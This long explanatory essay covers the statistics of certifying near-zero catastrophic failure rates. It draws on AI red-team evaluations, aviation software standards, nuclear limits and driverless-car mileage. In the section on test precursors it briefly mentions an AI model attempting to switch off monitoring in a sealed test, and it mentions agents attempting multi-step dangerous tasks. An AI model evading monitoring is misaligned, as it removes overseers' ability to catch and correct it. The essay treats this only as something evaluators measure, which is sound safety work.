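# Certifying a near-zero probability of catastrophic AI behaviour from observed behaviour

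## What a near-zero claim has to state, and how much testing it needs

Certifying an AI system from observed behaviour means using a record of its past behaviour to put a numerical limit on how often it will do something catastrophic in future. The problem arises when a developer wants to release a system, or a regulator has to decide whether to allow it, and the main evidence is that the system answered many test prompts or served many users without incident. Engineers met the same problem decades ago with the software that flies aircraft, and drug regulators meet it whenever a clinical trial ends without a serious side effect. It is harder for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they accept almost any text as input and a popular one may receive billions of requests.

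Finding a failure is a different task from bounding the failure rate. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) imagine an aircraft's terrain warning system in which testers have found a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain that makes the alarm sound too late. This proves that the fault exists, but a certifying authority also needs to know how often aircraft encounter that combination. Testers can't learn that frequency by finding one bad case, or by searching for others and finding none.

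### The six parts of a checkable claim

"This system will almost certainly not cause a catastrophe" gives an inspector nothing to check. A version that an inspector could check might run as follows, for a hypothetical chatbot:

*With 95% confidence, the chance that one message from next year's traffic leads the assistant to contribute to an incident killing more than 50 people is at most p, so that over the N messages it will receive, the expected number of such incidents is at most 0.01.*

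This claim contains an event (the incident), a trial (one message), an input distribution (next year's traffic), an exposure (N messages), a numerical ceiling (p per message, 0.01 for the year) and a confidence level. If any one of them is missing, nobody can show that the developer is wrong.

The claim has to define the event precisely enough for an observer to tell afterwards whether it happened. Otherwise, a developer can decide after each incident that it did not count. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, has such a definition. In the law firm Mayer Brown's (2025) summary, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Coroners and insurers could settle the figures, though people could still dispute whether the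 model "materially contributed". Developers' own documents tend to be less precise. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that "meaningful uplift", a phrase companies use for help with biological weapons, names the right worry but not the quantity needed for consistent enforcement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for its statement of risk tolerance, in part because the company ruled out "severe harm" without defining it.

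A trial is one unit of observation, and the same record gives different rates in different units. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early chatbot. Four of 328 test prompts drew a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, so they scored 1,640 responses but reported a count of prompts. Four in 328 is therefore a rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, and the card does not report how many of those scored as more harmful than a refusal. Industrial standards have to specify the unit. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a compilation, lists the ceilings for the strictest safety level in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics: one failure in 10,000 demands for equipment that rarely has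 to act, and one dangerous failure in 100 million hours for equipment that runs continuously.

A system's failure probability depends on the inputs it receives. Ray and Thakkar give a toy program with a fault that only inputs of 50 or more can trigger. Such inputs make up 0.57% of the traffic they assume, so the program fails at most that often. If it received only large inputs, it could fail up to 100% of the time, with no change to the code. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, account for this in chatbot tests by multiplying the share of harmful requests a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real chat logs. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 4.9% of hate prompts, a ratio of roughly two. Hate requests are also nearly three times as common as self-harm requests,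 so per user query, failures on hate requests are about six times as common.

The number of failures to expect depends on exposure, meaning how much the system is used, as well as on the failure rate. At a billion messages a day, one failure per million messages means a thousand failures daily. For AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the exposure also has to include how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps that an agent must pass in order. Testers start the agent at each step ten times, and all forty attempts fail. They want to conclude, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task during a campaign of attempts, where each try at a step counts as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the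 beginning, the forty failures support that conclusion for a campaign of up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps each step it has passed, they support it for only 10.

The claim must also state a ceiling on the probability and a confidence level. "Almost certainly" might mean 95% or 99.9999999%, and existing AI rules do not specify which. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) found no figure for acceptable risk in any of the rules it reviewed, including the EU's AI Act, the American NIST risk framework and the Council of Europe's AI convention. A ceiling needs a confidence level because any record supports any ceiling at some confidence; ten clean trials, for example, support a ceiling of one in a million at 0.001% confidence.

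### The bound from a clean record

Suppose that each trial produces the event with probability p, and that n trials pass without one. Statisticians call the absence of events a zero-numerator result; "clean record" is plainer. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have been a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

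Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

The exact expression is the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for zero events, and the approximation is called the "rule of three". In Kaur's worked examples, getting no harmful answers to 520 prompts does not rule out a rate as high as 0.57%, about one in 174. A ceiling of 1% requires 299 prompts with no harmful answers, and a ceiling of 0.1% requires about 3,000. The bound holds only for the distribution that produced the test inputs, and only if the trials are independent.

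*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, traces the first discussion of the rule of three in the medical literature to 1975. It describes how regulators apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and warns that an unobserved side effect can end up with a higher listed frequency than it really has. This happens when the rule's upper limit is read as an estimate. If 300 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the rule gives an upper limit of one in 100, but the true rate may well be zero.

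Choosing a different confidence level changes only the 3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* argues for choosing the level to suit the study. In general the numerator is ln(1/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of error, which gives 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%. Moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence therefore takes a little over twice as many trials, while every tenfold cut in the ceiling takes ten times as many.

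The choice of formula can affect the number of samples required far more than the confidence level does. Levy and Perl suggest using Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound on how far an average can stray from its true value, to calculate in advance how many samples a ceiling of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires. With that inequality, the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the ceiling, so the test requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples. The zero-failure calculation requires 4.6 billion. Both methods are valid, but Hoeffding's inequality is impractical for rare events because it requires so many samples.

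### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes the method, not the probability that a particular system is safe enough. If a system's true failure rate is above the ceiling, a test of this size will reveal at least one failure at least 95 times in 100. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 systems on 299 prompts each, and every system fails slightly more than 1% of the time. About 50 will pass by luck and be certified as failing "at most 1%, with 95% confidence", and all 50 certificates will be false. If all 1,000 systems had failure rates of at most 1%, every certificate would be true. To get from a clean record to the probability that a particular system is safe enough, an assessor needs a prior, meaning the probabilities assigned to the possible failure rates before the test.

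The guarantee also assumes a single test with rules set beforehand. A developer who tests up to fourteen unacceptable versions, planning to publish the first clean run, has about an even chance of getting one.

The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes aleatory from epistemic probability. The chance that a fair die shows a six is aleatory because it is a property of the die. An assessor's doubt about whether the die is fair is epistemic, and evidence can reduce it without changing the die. The difference matters over many trials. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system never fails and allows a 1% chance that it fails once in a thousand trials. The probability of failure on the next trial is then one in 100,000. Over a million trials, the assessor thinks there will very probably be no failures, but otherwise about a thousand.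 A second system, known to fail once in 100,000 trials, has the same probability of failure on the next trial, but over a million trials it will almost surely fail, about ten times. For a catastrophe that must not happen even once, the first system is much the better choice, although the expected number of failures is ten in both cases.

Careful writers make this mistake too. The same chapter reports guidance under which nearly 500,000 failure-free hours give 99% confidence that software "will run for 100,000 hours without a failure". Under the 4.6/n rule, that much testing gives 99% confidence only that the failure *rate* is at most one per 100,000 hours. Software with exactly that rate has only a 37% chance of running for 100,000 hours without a failure.

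### Three hundred times the exposure

How many clean trials does the chatbot claim need? Over an exposure of N trials the expected number of events is N × p. Holding that to 0.01 requires p ≤ 0.01/N. A clean record of n trials gives p ≤ 3/n, and setting the two equal gives

n = 300N.

If at most a hundredth of an expected event is tolerable, the system must pass 300 times as many trials as it will face in use to establish this with 95% confidence. This multiple is ln(1/δ) divided by the tolerated expected number of events, where 1 − δ is the confidence level. It does not depend on the system or on N, the number of trials in use. At 95% confidence, the multiple is 3 if one expected event is tolerable and 30 if a tenth of an event is. At 99% confidence, it is 460 for a hundredth. Counting ten-message conversations instead of single messages leaves the multiple unchanged, because it divides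 both N and the number of test trials, n, by ten.

If the hypothetical assistant handles a billion messages a day, it handles 365 billion a year, so the ceiling is 0.01 divided by 3.65 × 10¹¹, or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ per message. The clean record must cover about 110 trillion messages, which is 300 years of the assistant's traffic.

| Clean trials | Highest rate per message still open, at 95% confidence | Expected events in a year at that rate |
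|---|---|---|
| 520 | 5.7 × 10⁻³ | about 2 billion |
| 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 1.1 million |
| 1 billion (one day's traffic) | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | about 1,100 |
| 365 billion (one year's traffic) | 8.2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 |
| 110 trillion (300 years' traffic) | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.01 |

Nobody believes that a chatbot with a million clean test messages might cause a million mass-casualty incidents next year, but that is because we already know such incidents are rare and hard to bring about, not because of the test. The fourth row is more sobering, because even a full year of real use without an incident does not, by itself, rule out a rate of three incidents in the following year.

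The multiple is easier to meet when exposure is small. A specialist tool that answers 1,000 queries a year needs 300,000 clean trials, which a laboratory can run automatically. A claim about the big assistant that covers only tomorrow needs 300 days of clean traffic. But the record has to come from the same software. According to the chapter on Littlewood and Rushby, the version must not change, the operating conditions must match the intended use exactly, and the failure detector must be perfect. The chapter explains that software is full of branching points, so a slight change in the inputs or the code can change its behaviour greatly. A developer who updates the model therefore has to restart the count, unless a further argument justifies using the old record.

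A developer could also reduce the share of traffic that needs testing by proving that the rest cannot cause a failure. In Ray and Thakkar's toy program, an automated solver proves the fault impossible for every input below 50. Those inputs make up 99.43% of the traffic and need no testing, and each test on the remainder gives as much evidence as about 176 tests on the whole. If someone could prove that only one message in a thousand could cause a catastrophe, the assistant's 300 years of testing would fall to under four months. Such proofs do not exist for language models. Levy and Perl put the practical limit of exact verification at networks of a few thousand neurons, so the claim that most messages to a chatbot are harmless has to rest on judgement.

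### What the tests count instead

Testers cannot stage a real catastrophe, so they count precursors, such as a usable answer to a question about weapons or an attempt to switch off monitoring inside a sealed test environment. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, then decides whether each trial contained a precursor.

Graders miss things. If the grader catches a share s of the real failures, the chance that a trial produces a *recorded* failure is s × p, the clean-record equation becomes (1 − sp)ⁿ = 0.05, and the bound loosens to

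p ≈ 3/(sn).

A grader that catches half the failures doubles the testing needed, from 300 years to 600 for the assistant. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who read that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how many patients the investigators followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. Also, s is an average over kinds of failure. If the grader never recognises one kind, s is zero for that kind, and no number of trials will bound its probability.

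Since s is unknown, it needs testing too, for example by planting known failures among the transcripts. If the grader flags all 100 planted failures, the rule of three puts its miss rate at no more than 3%, so s is at least 0.97. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of error, so the combined claim holds at 90% confidence. It also holds only for failures that resemble the planted ones, which are limited to kinds people already know how to recognise. Kaur recommends a broader check, a positive control, which runs the whole test procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability and records how often the procedure brings it out. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report the result.

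Kaur points out that the scoring rule defines the event the test counts, so a stricter grader, one that flags borderline answers, yields a higher failure rate from the same model. A bound on the rate of this wider class of answers also bounds the rate of the worst ones inside it, but a clean record becomes much harder to get.

The larger gap is between precursor and catastrophe. Suppose a fraction q of precursors cause a catastrophe, and no catastrophe happens without a precursor. The number of clean trials needed then falls from 300N to 300qN/s. If q is one in a thousand and the grader catches 90% of failures (s = 0.9), the assistant needs a clean record about as long as four months of traffic. All of this reduction comes from q, which the tests do not measure.

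Nuclear regulators use the same structure and set numerical limits on both the earlier event and the later one. The table in *upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk* gives the United States ceilings as 10⁻⁴ a year for damage to a reactor core and 10⁻⁵ for a large release of radioactivity. The French figures are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷. If a plant were exactly at both American ceilings, one core accident in ten would lead to a large release; at the French ceilings, it would be one in a hundred. Engineers can examine the containment building that is meant to prevent such a release. Whether a chatbot's answer about a pathogen leads to an outbreak depends on things like laboratory skill, access to materials and police attention, so a defensible q is much harder to obtain. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a proxy such as a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

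The assumption that no catastrophe happens without a counted precursor may be even weaker. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for risks their designers specified in advance, and only two look for unforeseen behaviour.

### Choosing a tolerable ceiling

The figure of 0.01 expected events a year is illustrative, and it is lenient by the standards of older industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) collects some of those standards. American aviation rules allow conditions that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable. Safety engineers also use the ALARP principle, which obliges an operator to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably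 practicable". If a regulator held the chatbot to 10⁻⁴ events a year, the clean record would have to cover 30,000 times a year's exposure, or three million times at 10⁻⁶.

A failure rate borrowed from another field must be stated with its unit. One in a billion per flight-hour is a strict limit, but the same figure per *message* would allow the assistant a catastrophe every day. Levy and Perl keep the aviation figure per operating hour when they apply it to a car's automatic braking system, and they divide it among the conditions the car will meet, such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. Each condition has its own limit, and the limits, weighted by how often each condition occurs, must add up to no more than the total. The same method would suit a chatbot's topics, or several chatbots that share a market. Ziosi and colleagues describe how overall risk can climb unnoticed without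 a common total, because developers compare each new model with their own last one or a competitor's and every step looks small.

Levy and Perl insist that the ceiling is a value judgement, like a speed limit, which accepts some deaths in return for mobility. They want a public authority to set it openly before testing starts. That seems right, if only because a developer who picks the ceiling after testing can always pick one that the record supports. Kaur instead derives a stopping point from relative losses. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. The rule is coherent, but it moves the dispute to the factor of 100, because there is no agreed way to weigh deaths on a large scale against a few months' delay.

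Surveys suggest that the public wants the risk from AI to be very low, but they don't establish a specific threshold. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey of 933 Australians in which 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. The aviation answer doesn't specify a unit of risk. Noetel compares a one-in-30-million risk of death per flight with forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, but a passenger's risk on one flight has to be converted before it can be compared with the world's risk over several decades. There is more agreement about who should set the thresholds. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally held that neither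 companies nor governments should set them alone.

So far, developers have mostly not stated a probability of harm. Ziosi and colleagues find that their frameworks rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of skill that trigger extra precautions. California's SB 53 defines the event and requires large developers to report on their risk assessments. But Moses (2026) noted in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* in November 2026 that nothing in the state's law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

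## Aircraft software and the target of one failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation has had a numerical limit on catastrophic failures since the development of Concorde. The limit is one failure in a billion flight hours, and engineers have argued since the 1980s about whether anyone can show that a computer program meets it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, revised the underlying rule in 2024. The revised rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires that every catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), puts "extremely improbable" at an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour.

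A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit of one such failure in a billion hours is an average over the working life of every aircraft of the type. The guidance therefore defines the event, the trial and the exposure, but it sets no confidence level. The FAA asks applicants to treat uncertainty conservatively, and it can accept a calculated figure up to three times the limit. A calculated figure below 10⁻⁹ is not enough for approval if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

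The figure dates from the 1960s, when British officials were certifying Concorde. By the FAA's account, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems. They therefore set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such accidents combined. Analysing every hazard to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share of the limit, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

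A ceiling of one failure in a billion hours is less extreme than it sounds when applied to a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the chance of at least one such failure at about 0.1 if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years. This implies a total of 100 million flight hours, or about 3,300 a year for each aircraft. They consider the requirement reasonable because the system is likely to be one of many on board. If all 100 of the assumed failure conditions were exactly at their ceilings, the fleet would suffer about ten catastrophes over the 30 years.

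### Why the figure leaves out software

Engineers calculate a rate of 10⁻⁹ from larger rates rather than observing it directly. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present one time in a thousand, and a second fault, dangerous only in combination with the first, occurs once in a million hours. Multiplying the two figures gives one catastrophe in a billion hours. This is valid only if the faults are independent, which is often a fair assumption when parts wear out in separate boxes with separate power supplies.

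Software does not wear out, so a fault in a program is a design mistake. It is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. Programmers also cannot build in a safety margin as bridge engineers do, by designing for heavier loads than the bridge will carry, because a program that copes with a heavy load may still fail on an ordinary combination of inputs.

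Littlewood and Strigini therefore quote the aviation requirement with the words "excluding software faults". The committee behind DO-178, the industry's standard for aircraft software, had tried to quantify the errors left in a program after checking. It concluded that the available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the necessary level, so the standard sets out good practice and documentation instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that the current version, DO-178C, still warns against deriving a failure rate from the level of rigour that a developer followed. The FAA likewise accepts "development assurance" for complex systems, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

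Littlewood and Strigini criticise this arrangement. They say that regulators require a very low failure probability, nobody can prove that a program has achieved it, and so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They also argue that if the 10⁻⁹ figure comes from a risk analysis of the whole aircraft, it has to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes.

### Inference from failure-free hours

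Strigini (2025) recalls in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that Littlewood began asking in the 1980s how Airbus had gone from a requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour to a claim that it had been met. He was asking about fly-by-wire, in which computers sit between the pilot's controls and the aircraft's moving surfaces. The 1993 paper works out how far testing could help answer the question.

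Littlewood and Strigini assume that failures arrive at a constant average rate of λ per hour. A program with that rate gets through the next t hours without failing with probability e^(−λt). This is the exponential model. Since nobody knows λ, an assessor starts with a prior over its possible values. They choose a Gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ).

The numbers *a* and *b* express the assessor's belief, which is roughly that of someone who has already seen *a* failures in *b* hours. This belief implies an average rate of *a*/*b* failures per hour.

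Now the program runs for t₀ hours without failing. A program with rate λ does that with probability e^(−λt₀). Multiplying the prior by this probability leaves a Gamma distribution of the same form, with b + t₀ in place of b. Averaging e^(−λt) over the updated distribution gives the chance of surviving another t hours:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

An assessor with no earlier knowledge might treat all rates as equally likely, which corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0. The formula then reduces to

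t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failing, a program has a 1,000/1,010, or 0.990, chance of completing a 10-hour flight and a one-half chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. For its median time to failure to reach 10⁹ hours, it must first run for 10⁹ hours without failing, which would take one copy about 114,000 years. For a 90% chance of completing the 100 million hours of the fleet above without failing, it must first run for 900 million hours without failing.

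Treating all failure rates as equally likely is an odd way to represent ignorance, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is unrealistic. The more obvious choice, shrinking both a and b towards zero, fails when the test shows no failures, because the formula then implies that the program will run for ever, however short the test. Treating all rates as equally likely also agrees with the zero-failure bound, since it gives a 95% probability after such a test that λ is below 3/t₀. Assessors who dislike this prior therefore gain little by switching to confidence bounds.

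An assessor who relies on a more favourable prior has to begin with almost all the confidence that the test is supposed to supply. Littlewood and Strigini consider a milder requirement, a median time to failure of a million hours, and calculate what the assessor must have believed beforehand for 1,000 hours of testing without failure to be enough. With prior parameters a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, the assessor must already have given the program a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, which the test raises to 50%. With a = 0.5, the starting figure is 49.9%.

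In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion from classical test planning. They consider a system that is allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ on a 10-hour mission, or one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. Testing a single copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing ten copies at once, about as many as budgets for such expensive systems allow, would take 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would take 114 years. One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

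### Finding and fixing faults

Developers usually repair a program after each failure during testing. Statisticians have built "reliability growth" models that estimate how reliable the program has become from the lengthening gaps between failures. Littlewood and Strigini think these models often give accurate predictions at modest levels of reliability. They apply one to the test record of a military-style command and control system, and its estimates show that further improvement becomes harder as testing goes on.

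| Failures found so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the first row and the last, the testers spent nearly twelve times as long for less than a fourfold improvement. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and programmers remove them. The remaining faults appear rarely, so each takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out by testing except to run the repaired program for a long time.

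Butler and Finelli extrapolate this process to aviation levels, using an experiment on six programs in which the failure rate fell steadily, on a logarithmic scale, with each bug removed. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second must fail on fewer than about 3 in 10¹⁵ of them to meet the requirement for a 10-hour mission. For one of the programs, the trend reaches that level after 23 bugs are removed, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure. For the other five, the wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these figures are valid only if the trend continues far beyond the half-dozen bugs that produced it.

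### Evidence from outside the test

If testing cannot give a developer enough confidence, the most common alternative is to argue that the same team, using the same methods, has built good systems before. Suppose that n earlier products all met the requirement. Starting from ignorance about the method, the chance that the next one will meet it too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, so the new product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this estimate generous, because developers have little quantitative evidence that their past products reached such levels, and nobody knows how to measure whether two projects are alike. They ask how closely, if at all, building an automatic landing system resembles building a fly-by-wire system.

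Redundancy looks more promising, because it makes very low hardware failure rates possible. For software, several teams each write their own version of a program, and a voting mechanism rejects any output that disagrees with the rest. Butler and Finelli calculate the failure rate for three versions that each give a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in 10¹² runs, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run a second. Without independence, the rate could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

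Experiments have found that versions do not fail independently. In the best-known one, by Knight and Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the experimenters ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers make similar mistakes, and Littlewood and Strigini add that even versions with nothing in common would still fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two such versions fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in a million inputs, but they fail together once in 10,000.

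A team could try to measure joint failures directly, but that would again take too many hours of testing. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. The testers might then assume that the versions fail independently and claim a rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low. Redundancy does help. One reanalysis of the Knight and Leveson data, which Daniels and Tudor cite, found that a vote among three versions was five to nine times as reliable as a single version, but aviation would need an improvement of several orders of magnitude.

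A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification does not remove the need for statistics. The basic difficulty is that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Proofs can also contain errors, although Littlewood and Strigini expected better tools to reduce that problem. Tools have improved since then. Daniels and Tudor describe a trial on automotive software in which the organisers had planted 48 errors. Human reviewers and two automated tools all found the 48, and a tool from Tudor's own company, based on formal methods, found a 49th and worked 60% to 80% faster. The trial is good evidence that formal methods find errors efficiently, but it did not measure how often a program that passes will fail in use.

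The remaining approach is to change a trusted design in small steps and keep each version in service long enough to build up a record. This works best when engineers understand how the parts interact. Even in a mechanical structure, strengthening one part can shift strain to another that was not designed to carry it. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large programs, repairs eventually become as likely to make the software worse as better.

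Combining these kinds of evidence has limited value, because each leaves a doubt that the next is too weak to remove. For the developer with ten successes out of ten, the chance that a new product misses the requirement is about 8%. Suppose a product that misses it would fail once in 100,000 hours. Such a product would pass a 1,000-hour test 99% of the time, so if the new product passes, the chance that it misses the requirement is still about 8%. Its expected failure rate is then about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 800 times the ceiling, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the process failed this time.

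### The record in service

Some complex software has nevertheless been extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention the American telephone network, whose switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Daniels and Tudor make a stronger case using aircraft software. They know of no passenger aircraft lost because software certified under DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements, despite nearly 30 years of such certification and about 27,000 commercial jets in service. They conclude that the standard has proved sufficient.

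Littlewood and Strigini had accepted from the start that good practice might produce such a system, but they argued that "we would not know of our achievement" until the product had been in use for a very long time. The aircraft record fits this. If each jet flies 3,300 hours a year, a fleet of 27,000 accumulates about 90 million hours a year, and would need about 33 years without a failure to bring the 95% upper bound on the failure rate down to 10⁻⁹ per hour. The real fleet was smaller for much of the period and flew many different programs, so the record comes fairly close to the target only as an average over all of them. Those hours were also flown after certification, with passengers on board.

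The result also depends on which events one counts. Daniels and Tudor count accidents in which software departed from its requirements. They note that in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software did what its requirements specified, which was to push the nose fully down after a sensor failed. The FAA's definition of a failure condition includes the effects of mistakes in requirements, so these crashes count under that definition.

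Daniels and Tudor also object to the exponential model because a program's chance of failing need not be the same on every run. They give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails the next day. They add that running a million copies for an hour each provides no evidence about a program's second hour. These objections make a clean record weaker evidence for certification than the formula suggests. Littlewood and Strigini had explicitly set aside the question of whether test conditions match those in use, and the leap-year program shows how important that question is. Both sides agree that testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour in advance, but they disagree about whether this makes it acceptable to certify without a number.

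### Doubt about the certificate

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, respond to people who had used their argument to defend the existing practice. Some engineers wanted to drop probabilities and adopt stricter methods, while others thought DO-178B had been right to certify software without a numerical probability of failure. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between the two sets of practices still means arguing about probabilities, because the question is which set would make accidents rarer.

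They found their main conclusion still valid after 20 years. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but it was now doubtful whether the test equipment and the grader, which software testers call the "oracle", were reliable enough. Some requirements had also become stricter. The shutdown system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁷ each time it was called on. For the equivalent system in a proposed new reactor, the limit was 10⁻⁹.

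Littlewood and Strigini also came to see good engineering practice as evidence for a probability that a program is perfect, rather than for any particular failure rate, because careful design and proof aim to remove faults altogether. But under the formula for past successes, an assessor would need to have seen 98 earlier programs, all perfect, to be 99% sure that the next one is perfect too.

In 2025, Strigini applied the same reasoning to certificates. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, while the other 10% have a probability of 10⁻². A passenger who knows nothing more about a new model faces a risk of about one in a thousand per flight. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance that the certificate is wrong, so tightening the certified figure from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ would make practically no difference.

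Safe operation then reduces the risk, but by how much depends on how often a wrongly certified model would crash. A thousand clean flights would almost rule out a model that crashes once in a hundred flights, but would be only weak evidence against one that crashes once in ten thousand. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore assumes the least favourable possibility consistent with what the assessor knows. Strigini also recommends "backup claims", weaker limits that would hold even if the main claim were false. If separate evidence established that a wrongly certified model had an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁴, the passenger's initial risk would fall from one in a thousand to about one in 100,000.

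The lowest failure probability anyone can defend depends on the system. Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea, attributed to them by other writers, that software has a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take, on average, to produce the first failure in software that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per 10-hour mission. It would take about 16 months if the system receives one input a day and each test lasts a tenth of a second, but over a million years for flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second. Designers can also rely less on the software. Under British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993, assessors were never to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

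## Driverless cars and the use of prior evidence

A car's safety target is much easier to test than an airliner's, at least if the standard is the average human driver. Traffic in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. At 30 miles an hour, that is one death in about three million hours, more than 300 times the rate that aviation rules allow for a catastrophic failure condition. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a driverless fleet must travel to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

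The calculation is the zero-failure bound, with a mile as the trial and the human death rate as the ceiling:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

Many fleets that are safer than human drivers would fail this test. A fleet with half the death rate of human drivers would have a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of that rate a 74% chance. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

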